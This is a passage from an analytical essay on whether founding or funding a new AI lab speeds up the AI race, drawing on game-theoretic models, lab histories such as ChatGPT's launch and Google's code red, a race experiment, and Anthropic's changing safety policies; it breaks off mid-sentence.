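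The result also depends on the assumed danger. If a race at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ can explain why labs would stop at half of their computing power. At 10%, for example, a month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.63%, but three labs would demand a cut of 0.75% to accept that delay, even if there were no prize. They would go faster than Gan assumed regardless of competition, which leaves less room for a newcomer to speed them up. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those answers were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

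A short takeoff has a similar effect. With the same κ and a takeoff that takes 12 months at Gan's reference speed, three labs already race at the 95% limit, so a fourth can't make them go faster. With a 36-month takeoff, the three labs race at only 33%.

#### Whose hazard does a new lab add to?

In the main version of the model, the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so when a fourth lab opens, the danger from each of the other three falls by a quarter. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is odd for a dangerous technology, because a new lab's experiments would not normally make its rivals' experiments safer.

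Gan also works out what happens if every lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs and 8.3% for three, but it falls to 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Adding labs no longer gives each lab a reason to count less of its own hazard. Each lab still has more rivals to take the prize from, but beyond three labs it matters more that the prize shrinks relative to everything else. The fourth lab would therefore slow its rivals slightly. Total risk still rises with every added lab up to five, the largest number Gan tested, because each one is another source of danger.

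In the model, whether a fourth lab makes the others faster or slower depends on an assumption unrelated to their ambition, and the version in which they speed up uses the less realistic assumption. This is the most serious weakness in the model's answer about speed. The result that total risk rises is more reliable because it holds in both versions.

#### New money or the same pool?

In Gan's model, each lab that joins the race brings its own computing power, equal to that of each other lab. The fixed-pool result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assumes that a new lab's resources reduce what the others have.

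A real new lab usually takes some resources from its rivals and brings others that are new to the field. Anthropic took scarce researchers from OpenAI, but its first $124 million may have been new to the industry. Chips can be partly both, because a new lab's orders may lengthen the queue for other buyers at first but also encourage manufacturers to expand. The more a new lab takes from its rivals, the less it adds to the field's total resources, and the more its effect depends on changing how everyone uses them.

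#### A newcomer far behind the leaders

In both 2026 models, the labs are equally strong. But a new lab is usually far behind, and its rivals may hardly notice it.

This is clearest in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public. The leading team's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 20%. A new team with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, because it is only third. One with 0.55 cuts the leader's safety level to 5%. One with 0.9 takes the lead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 30%. New teams make disaster more likely on average, but the effect of any particular team depends on its capability relative to the others'.

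Askell and colleagues similarly argue that in a race with no finish line, where companies compete to stay ahead, a leader with a larger advantage has less reason to trade safety for speed.

How far a lab trails matters less in Gan's model, because finishing first doesn't guarantee the prize. A third lab that finished a year behind two tied leaders would still have about a 17% chance of winning. A founding investor might reasonably expect a new lab to have little effect on its rivals for some years, then a much larger one if it catches up. Rivals might react earlier if they expect it to catch up.

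A new competitor could also give other companies a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back to free-ride on a rival's experience. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A lab founded by people from an existing lab is therefore more likely to lead to premature release than one with an original approach, at least at first, because its founders are likely to start with the methods they already know.

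### What if the new lab goes slowly or shares its work?

The labs in these models want to win, but some founders say they want to make the race safer. Whether the theory allows this is a separate question from whether any real lab has done it.

If one company can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A lead matters less when a rival isn't trying to take it. A publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect. So an extra competitor isn't always harmful in this model, but its rivals must be able to rely on its caution. A start-up that will need billions from new investors may find it hard to offer that assurance.

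The effect is weaker in Gan's calibration. If one of three labs drops to the very slow pace that a common rule would set, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three labs adopted that pace. Slowing down this much amounts to little more than leaving the race, because the slow lab would finish about four years after the others and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize.

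The same arithmetic is discouraging for someone founding a cautious lab. Rivals can almost ignore a lab that goes slowly enough to be safe, but if it keeps up with them to have influence, it becomes another competitor they are trying to beat.

A lab that slows down slightly can make its rivals speed up. Gan finds that when the labs are nearly level, rivals slow down in response only if the prize (Π) is large enough compared with what each lab keeps anyway (B). Π must be more than three times B with three labs, and more than eight times B with four. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up unless they are already at their limit.

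Sharing research works much better in its ideal form. If every lab published each advance in capability immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also move all of them towards the danger together, so each would take into account all the hazard it added. In Gan's model, the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule even if no rule existed. But this requires every lab to publish everything immediately, so a single new lab that shared its findings would not be enough. Delays give the publishing lab a head start, private research gives labs a reason to race again, and foreign competitors can read the results too.

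A binding limit on speed would make the number of labs, N, much less important, because the hurdle under a common rule is r, which doesn't depend on N. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no binding limit on speed. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord wouldn't change each lab's reason to speed up.

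### The two cheques in these models

The investor in the earlier worked example could write a $50 million founding cheque, with a 10% chance of determining whether the lab exists, or a $500 million growth cheque, of which other investors would replace all but $25 million. The models give reason to treat these as different kinds of act, but the founding cheque is not always worse in them.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, founding money that divides existing resources among more labs increases both speed and risk. Growth money always brings AGI sooner, but it may reduce risk when there are few labs. Past a critical number of labs, growth money increases risk instead, and founding another lab could push the industry past that number. The growth result is only a rough guide to a single investment, because it describes more resources for every lab, while an investor usually funds one.

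Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the effect of growth money depends on which lab receives it. If the leader has a capability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, growth money that raises the leader to 0.65 increases its safety level from 20% to 25%. The same improvement in the runner-up would instead reduce the leader's safety level to 15%. An investor who wanted more caution would therefore do better to fund a clear leader than the lab about to catch it, and would do worst by founding a lab that soon drew level.

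Gan's model doesn't include growth money, but its formula for arrival dates gives a rough estimate of the effect. The $25 million was 0.25% of the established lab's annual budget. With 0.25% more computing power throughout the takeoff, the lab would finish about ten hours sooner. Its rivals would barely respond, because in the three-lab calibration the prize is exactly three times B, where a small change in one lab's position has no effect on the others' choices.

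A founding cheque with a 10% chance of creating the fourth lab would shorten the takeoff by an expected ten days if the lab became as strong as the other three. If the lab, once created, had only a 10% chance of reaching the frontier and no effect otherwise, the expected reduction would be one day. If each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard, the fourth lab would slow its rivals slightly, so the cheque would not shorten the takeoff, but it would still add to the risk.

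## What did rivals do when new labs appeared?

Emails, court exhibits and executives' own statements make clear that the people running AI labs worried about one another. It is harder to prove that the worry changed what they did, because most of them already had similar plans. Still, people often describe the history of AI labs as a chain in which each new lab provoked the next. According to the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), for example, every split between the founders created more competition and pushed the companies to advance AI faster.

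### OpenAI's launch and DeepMind's counteroffers

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. This applies the replacement argument to a whole technology. If AI is coming anyway, a new lab changes who builds it but not when. The argument leaves out the possibility that Google would speed up in response to the new lab.

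DeepMind, which Google owned, did respond, at least in what it offered researchers. On the morning of OpenAI's launch that December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers the next day to try to kill it. His information was second-hand, but OpenAI acted on it. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers, according to a later message from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman to offer new recruits even more and said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

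The emails are good evidence that fear of Google motivated OpenAI's founders, who wrote them privately and years before any lawsuit. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI sped Google up, because none of them shows DeepMind changing its research plans. Competition over pay moves researchers between labs, and adds to research only if it draws more people into the field. OpenAI also didn't start the bidding, since Google was already paying Ian Goodfellow, a researcher OpenAI wanted, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year.

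### Microsoft's worry about Google

In June 2019, a month before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates. Their exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became a trial exhibit. Scott admitted he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, another Google research team, while they were competing to win games, but became "very, very worried" when they applied the same computing systems to language.

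BERT, a Google language model, alarmed Scott. Microsoft had Google's design to copy, but needed about six months to train its own version because its computing systems weren't up to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. BERT-like models had just raised Google Search's score by ten percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

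Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits this exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment. Nadella's reply suggests that he had already decided, because he called the email a good explanation of why he wanted to do the deal. Microsoft had also been interested in OpenAI since at least September 2016, when Altman sent Musk proposed terms under which OpenAI would get $60 million of Microsoft's computing for $10 million.

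Microsoft was reacting mainly to Google, an established rival. Nadella testified that Google had been Microsoft's main competitor in AI since buying DeepMind, according to People Matters, so one new lab, DeepMind, may have contributed to the worry. But Google's own researchers built BERT, so Scott would have had the same reason for alarm if DeepMind had never existed. OpenAI offered Microsoft a faster way to catch up than training its own teams.

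Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have spent more on its own research teams. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own researchers. The speed-up from the deal is the difference between what OpenAI did with the machines and what Microsoft's researchers would have done with them. That difference was probably large, since Scott had judged Microsoft to be years behind.

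Nadella's testimony also shows that Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI seven months before ChatGPT came out, though the January 2023 deal looked like a response to ChatGPT's success. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was thinking of IBM's early personal computers, which helped make Microsoft the stronger company.

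### Did an unreleased chatbot hasten ChatGPT?

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* that Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. In a 2023 online discussion of Anthropic's strategy, one participant suspected that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The participant gave this explanation only about a 30% chance, but called it the best guess among many.

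A leak is plausible, because the blogger henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Anthropic had given some outsiders a private preview of Claude before ChatGPT appeared. The best account of OpenAI's motives is a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, based on interviews with current and former employees. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces it in full. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks instead. Some executives worried that rivals might release chatbots first, and they also thought feedback from an early release would help improve GPT-4.

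Roose doesn't name the rivals. Anthropic fits the description, but so does Google, which had a chatbot it hadn't released. Meta had already released one called BlenderBot, to little interest. Roose reports that OpenAI's staff updated a chatbot the company already had, so a demonstration of Claude better explains why the launch was hurried than why the chatbot existed. OpenAI had meant to offer chatbots a few months later anyway, so a leak could have brought the launch forward only by those few months.

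Other accounts make the decision sound less like a race. OpenAI's executives spent a whole meeting arguing about whether to release ChatGPT, and Altman favoured "just trying it", according to OODA Loop's summary of an interview with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at the company liked it much, according to Willison (2025). The night before the launch, Brockman predicted that it would get a single popular thread on Twitter, according to a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna (2023). Liam Fedus, another member of the team, said they realised only the next day that it was big (TechYes, 2024).

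People with such low expectations can't have thought they were starting an industry-wide race, but a company worried about being upstaged might well release a modest product quickly as a precaution. Competition probably brought the launch forward by some weeks or months. It is much less certain that Anthropic was the competitor OpenAI had in mind.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google is the clearest case of a company changing course because of a rival's product. Roose reports that it declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch and fast-tracked its own AI products. Managers gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz's summary of a report in Wired. Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, a little over 100 days after ChatGPT's launch.

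Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that "in a different world", Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025). If he meant a few months after November 2022, that is roughly when Bard appeared, so ChatGPT would have sped up Google's launch by almost nothing. That's hard to reconcile with the code red and the 100-day deadline. He may have meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, or he may have been playing down how far behind Google was. His statement therefore gives at best a rough idea of how much later Google would have launched if ChatGPT had not come first.

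Pichai said Google had waited because the chatbot still had many problems and he thought releasing it would have been risky, according to NDTV. He was excited when ChatGPT came out because "the window had shifted" in what the public would accept. In 2026 he again said that Google had held back over safety and reliability, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). This explanation flatters Google because it makes a missed opportunity look like prudence.

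It does, however, fit what the New York Times learned from interviews with more than 80 industry executives and researchers. Fears of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had slowed the large companies. After ChatGPT, those fears mattered less and companies prioritized products. ChatGPT may therefore have affected caution more than research, because it made Google willing to release something the company had already built.

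OpenAI was seven years old at the time of Google's code red and had spent billions of Microsoft's dollars. Founding donations and growth money both helped make that response possible, and it came too many years later for anyone in 2015 to have predicted it.

An established company can also cause this alarm. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red of his own and called for an intense push to improve ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025). Gemini 3 was a strong product from the company OpenAI had overtaken three years earlier. OpenAI's existence mattered in both episodes, because with only one serious company in the field, there would have been no rival to alarm.

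### Musk's xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. The Verge Today (2024) reports that he left OpenAI's board to found a competitor, incensed by Altman's decision to keep the lab's best work closed. But Musk had left the board in 2018, five years earlier. Quartz (2026) reports that he said at the 2026 trial that Microsoft's $10 billion investment convinced him OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. The deal came only two months before xAI's incorporation, so a connection is plausible. But Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning that mission, which gave him a strong motive to say the deal had changed his mind.

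Elon Musk might well have started an AI lab anyway. According to OpenAI, he said when he left in 2018 that he planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. He also had his own money and had long wanted to control such a project. OpenAI's success and his anger at its leaders probably explain why he acted in 2023.

Some critics trace xAI to Anthropic instead. In an online exchange, one argued that xAI and Inflection, a start-up that Suleyman co-founded, started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI intensified the race. Another participant thought both would have started once ChatGPT came out. That is a good answer for xAI, but Inflection began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's example might have encouraged Inflection's founders, although nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it did.

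### US labs and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's best models, R1 worked through problems step by step, but it cost much less to use and anyone could download it. A week later Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, in line with its December announcement that the model would come around the end of January. R1 more clearly influenced how OpenAI presented its models. R1 let users read its reasoning, which OpenAI's models mostly hid. When users asked Altman about this, he said that OpenAI would soon show more, and he credited R1 for the change. OpenAI began showing more of its models' reasoning within a week.

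That month, Amodei argued in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that R1's low cost was not very surprising, because the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling steeply for years and DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. He ran a competitor and wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to make DeepSeek look unexceptional. But if he was right, US labs would soon have faced the same price pressure from one another anyway.

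### How many months did Anthropic's existence save?

In a 2023 online exchange with Karnofsky, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had, over the previous nine months, brought forward the expected arrival of transformative AI by 3 to 5 months. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The critic based most of the estimate on a belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The critic thought very few companies were near the frontier, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and later with a plainer version of GPT-4.

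Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months earlier does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. He argued that researchers would have kept building larger models even if ChatGPT had been released later, and that the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4 would have appeared on the same date either way.

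Karnofsky described two ways an early ChatGPT could affect investment. If money arrives at a fixed pace once people become excited, exciting them three months sooner brings all of it forward by three months. If money depends on the best AI that investors can see, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters, because GPT-4 would soon have impressed them just as much. He guessed the real effect was in between. An earlier ChatGPT also brought policymakers' attention sooner, which could slow AI down later.

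The critic answered that 3 to 5 months was, if anything, too low, because earlier products attract money, talent and chip orders, which speed up later research, and AI also helps build better AI. Karnofsky didn't see how this could save more time than the original head start. Investment and talent would almost certainly have arrived at some point before transformative AI, he argued, so getting them three months earlier shouldn't bring transformative AI forward by more than three months.

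The evidence about GPT-4 favours Karnofsky. In mid-November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023. According to the AI Now Institute, GPT-4 came out that March, the same month as Bard, so it seems to have been more or less on schedule. Anthropic could still have influenced the schedule itself, but the critic gave no evidence of this.

Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he was not a neutral judge. He accepted that Anthropic might once have posed this danger. He said that in mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about the idea of a careful new lab, because he worried about the kind of speed-up the critic described. After ChatGPT set off a rush of its own, he thought another competitor could add much less to the speed-up.

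The disagreement makes a large difference to early investors. In the worked example, the founding cheque had an expected effect of 12 days, assuming the lab moved the frontier by four months, the middle of the critic's range. If the lab moved it by only two weeks, the expected effect would be less than a day and a half.

### The wider community's effect

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that ideas from AI safety, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the rationality community around LessWrong played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He suspected a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though he was unsure that the world would be better without the three labs. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* credits the remark to Habryka and his colleague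 Ben Pace, and adds that people who warn of doom have in practice been the greatest accelerators of AI.

Readers interpreted "quite large" very differently. One got the impression that Habryka meant more than a decade, and could not see how it could be that long. Early interest in AI safety might have helped some companies aim for human-level AI sooner and made it more respectable to spend millions on training general models. But demand from video games would still have produced fast chips, and cheaper chips would have encouraged more people to try training large models. A world that began ten years later would have started with better hardware, so the reader expected it to reach human-level AI less than four years after this one.

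Others in the discussion estimated the speed-up at about five years, and one had thought people were talking about 10 to 40. Another put the probability of a speed-up of more than a decade at about 3%, reasoning that someone would have tried the same methods within ten years once computing was cheap enough. One reply listed leading researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

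The blogger henryaj restated the charge in more detail in 2026. He wrote that Amodei and other early effective altruists helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants, and worked out how predictably the models improve with scale. In his view, this work made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He admits all of this might have happened anyway, but doubts that anyone else wanted to spend millions on large language models. Scott's 2019 email is a reason to think some people did, since Google was already using BERT in its products and had moved on to larger models.

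All of these figures are guesses, and they answer different questions:

| Estimate | What would have been absent? | What would have come later? |
|---|---|---|
| "A few months" (Pichai) | ChatGPT's launch in 2022 | Google's chatbot |
| 3 to 5 months (Karnofsky's critic) | Anthropic | Transformative AI |
| From months to over a decade (Habryka's readers) | The AI safety, effective altruist and rationality communities | Human-level AI |

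Adding these estimates together would count some effects twice. Anthropic is one of the three labs in Habryka's claim, so the community's effect already includes Anthropic's. Pichai's figure is in months, but it concerns a product. Converting it into months of transformative AI would require answering the question Karnofsky and his critic disagreed about.

Even estimates with the same endpoint might not add up, just as the separate effects of Ana, Ben and Carla didn't. If news of a chatbot at either Anthropic or Google was enough to make OpenAI hurry, removing one of those two companies wouldn't change the release date, but removing both would delay it.

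### An AI race in the laboratory

We can't observe how 2022 would have gone without Anthropic, but researchers can run many small races and watch how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

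In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. A player one step behind could therefore catch up by choosing Unsafe twice while the rival chose Safe. Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player in front when the game ended won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

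The researchers found neither of the two effects they had set out to test. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. When a player had just chosen Safe and the gap in the race was average, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

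The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This result was barely significant by the usual statistical standard (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

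The link with the rival's last move is also tentative, because it was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these patterns as associations, because each choice depends on the whole game up to that point. Two players who like taking risks, or who notice that Unsafe pays better, will tend to match each other without either reacting to the other.

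Every player also had exactly one rival throughout, so the experiment can suggest how competitors respond to each other's risks, but not what happens when a new competitor arrives. Adding a third player to some pairs halfway through would come much closer to reproducing the effect of founding a lab. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the most serious AI accidents would harm other people too.

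### Reaction or common cause?

Cheaper chips and better published methods reach every lab at about the same time, so several labs can release similar products within months of one another even if none is watching the others. By late 2022, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all built chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google released Bard. ChatGPT had made all three companies more eager to release something, but they could move that quickly only because their models were nearly ready.

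Dated plans are the best way to tell these explanations apart. If a company set a launch date before its rival's news and moved it afterwards, it was probably reacting. OpenAI released GPT-4 and o3-mini about when it had already planned to, so they are weak examples of a reaction, despite what Altman said about bringing releases forward. ChatGPT is a better example, because executives changed an existing plan in mid-November. Google's internal launch schedule from October 2022 would show how much time the code red saved, and OpenAI's messages from that autumn would show whether its executives were talking about Claude.

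The details of a response also help show whether a company was reacting to a rival or to cheaper computing. Cheaper computing makes many kinds of AI work easier at once, while a company reacting to a rival tends to copy a particular feature. OpenAI's decision to show more of its models' reasoning after R1 fits the second pattern, and Altman's explanation supports that reading.

Budgets and staff lists could show whether a reaction sped up AI as a whole. If Google moved researchers to chatbots from other projects, those projects should have slowed down in early 2023, and some of the apparent speed-up was only a change of priorities. If the speed-up came mainly from cheaper computing, chatbots and the other projects should have sped up together. If the code red led Google to buy chips and hire people it otherwise wouldn't have, ChatGPT increased the total work on AI. Comparing Google with a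 company that had the same technology but no search business to protect would help to separate the effect of cheaper computing from that of the code red, since cheaper chips would benefit both companies while ChatGPT threatened mainly Google.

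## Can a new lab make the race slower or safer?

A new lab can speed up its rivals, as OpenAI sped up Google, and still leave the world safer than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's founders hoped their lab would make the world safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls their theory that a company building AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

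Money that brings such a lab into existence could do a great deal of good if the theory is right, and as much harm if it is wrong. Suppose a founding cheque has a 10% chance of determining whether the lab exists, and the lab would either lower or raise the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The cheque then changes the risk by an expected 0.1 points, up or down. An investor who thinks the lab is 55% likely to lower the risk and 45% likely to raise it should expect the cheque to lower it by only 0.01 points. If those odds were reversed, the investor should expect the cheque to raise the risk by the same amount.

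### Taking researchers and chips from rivals

A new lab might slow an established one by hiring its staff. Anthropic's founders included leaders of the work on GPT-3, so their departure probably delayed OpenAI's work somewhat.

But OpenAI kept the methods they had developed and still released ChatGPT less than two years later. After the split, two organisations knew how to train such models. OpenAI had also lost some of the people most likely to argue for caution. Its internal schedules from before and after the departures would be the best evidence of any delay.

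A new lab might also divert money and chips from its competitors. In an online discussion, one participant guessed that venture capital invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to a start-up less interested in safety, and that Google would have spent its investment on its own AI teams. The participant thought diverting money and chips from Google and Meta was good on balance, but wanted to know more about how Google allocates them. Another doubted that Anthropic had made it much harder for OpenAI to raise money.

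Competition for chips can slow rivals until manufacturers expand to meet the extra demand. As Anthropic grows, it becomes harder for it to claim that it only uses chips someone else would have had. Even when it buys chips a rival would have bought, the world is safer only if it uses them more carefully than the rival would have.

### Early statements about the frontier

In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed large models to study safety but "shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. He also didn't want the company to stir up excitement about the latest advances.

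A year later, Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It gave a related reason for releasing Claude after holding it back: the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

That wording suggests Claude was still ahead in some way. A reader made the same point in a discussion of *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety*, after hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the front. Someone who had talked with Dario Amodei in October 2022 came away with the stronger impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for others to move first.

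The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 started an argument about whether Anthropic had abandoned this approach. Defenders replied that Claude 3 did little better than the year-old GPT-4, except on one test of difficult science questions. They also thought Anthropic's statements were closer to "stay on the frontier" than "stay behind it". A later critic objected that Anthropic itself had described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. By September 2026 there was much less to argue about, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race.

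Neither the interview nor *Core views* contains a promise never to lead, so the later releases did not break a written commitment. But an early backer who expected the company Amodei described in 2022 would have misjudged what they were funding. Founding investors are especially likely to make this mistake because they must decide years before anyone can test how a lab behaves.

The need for money may help explain the change. Critics pointed to a pitch in which Anthropic reportedly told investors that it aimed to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One participant replied that Anthropic could get ahead of newcomers while staying level with OpenAI, or keep its best models unreleased. Another found it hard to believe that investors would provide billions to a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

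### Safety practices that rivals copy

As an alternative to staying behind, Amodei proposes a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

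His account is first-hand, but he names no company or practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Rivals would then get a false picture of what attracts staff.

The evidence about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is better. In it, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards if its models became capable of certain kinds of harm, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built classifiers like Anthropic's,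 which check a model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons.

The replacement argument applies to good effects too, and it has some force for the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic didn't come up with alone. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that in 2023 he helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, develop and pitch the idea. He didn't join Anthropic full-time until January 2025. Without Anthropic, METR might have persuaded OpenAI or DeepMind to be the first to adopt such a policy, though perhaps later than Anthropic did or in a weaker form. Drafts that either company wrote before September 2023 would help show how much difference Anthropic made.

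Karnofsky also believes the policy changed Anthropic itself. Making its models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons required work from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the safeguards were worth the effort. In May 2025, Anthropic put them into use and narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not require that protection.

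### Why Anthropic changed its policy in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. It now has one list of what it will do alone and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the second list by itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

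It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger stricter safeguards, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. A single company might be unable to provide some future safeguards. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

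Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. He was concerned that Anthropic's models might well cross the next danger thresholds within two years, and that the company could then meet the old requirements only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something that would set it back as much. He thought a pause by one company would look like a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. METR's original proposal had allowed for a company to continue in some circumstances if its rivals did. But Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed itself to stopping.

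Some Anthropic staff had encouraged that impression. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that the policy, unlike any vague promises about not pushing the frontier, was an explicit commitment and that people should hold Anthropic to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

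Rivals can copy a lab that weakens its safety commitments as easily as one that strengthens them. GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it thinks honesty about limits is better than promises a company won't keep. It hopes they will instead copy the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the dangers of its models every three to six months.

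Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

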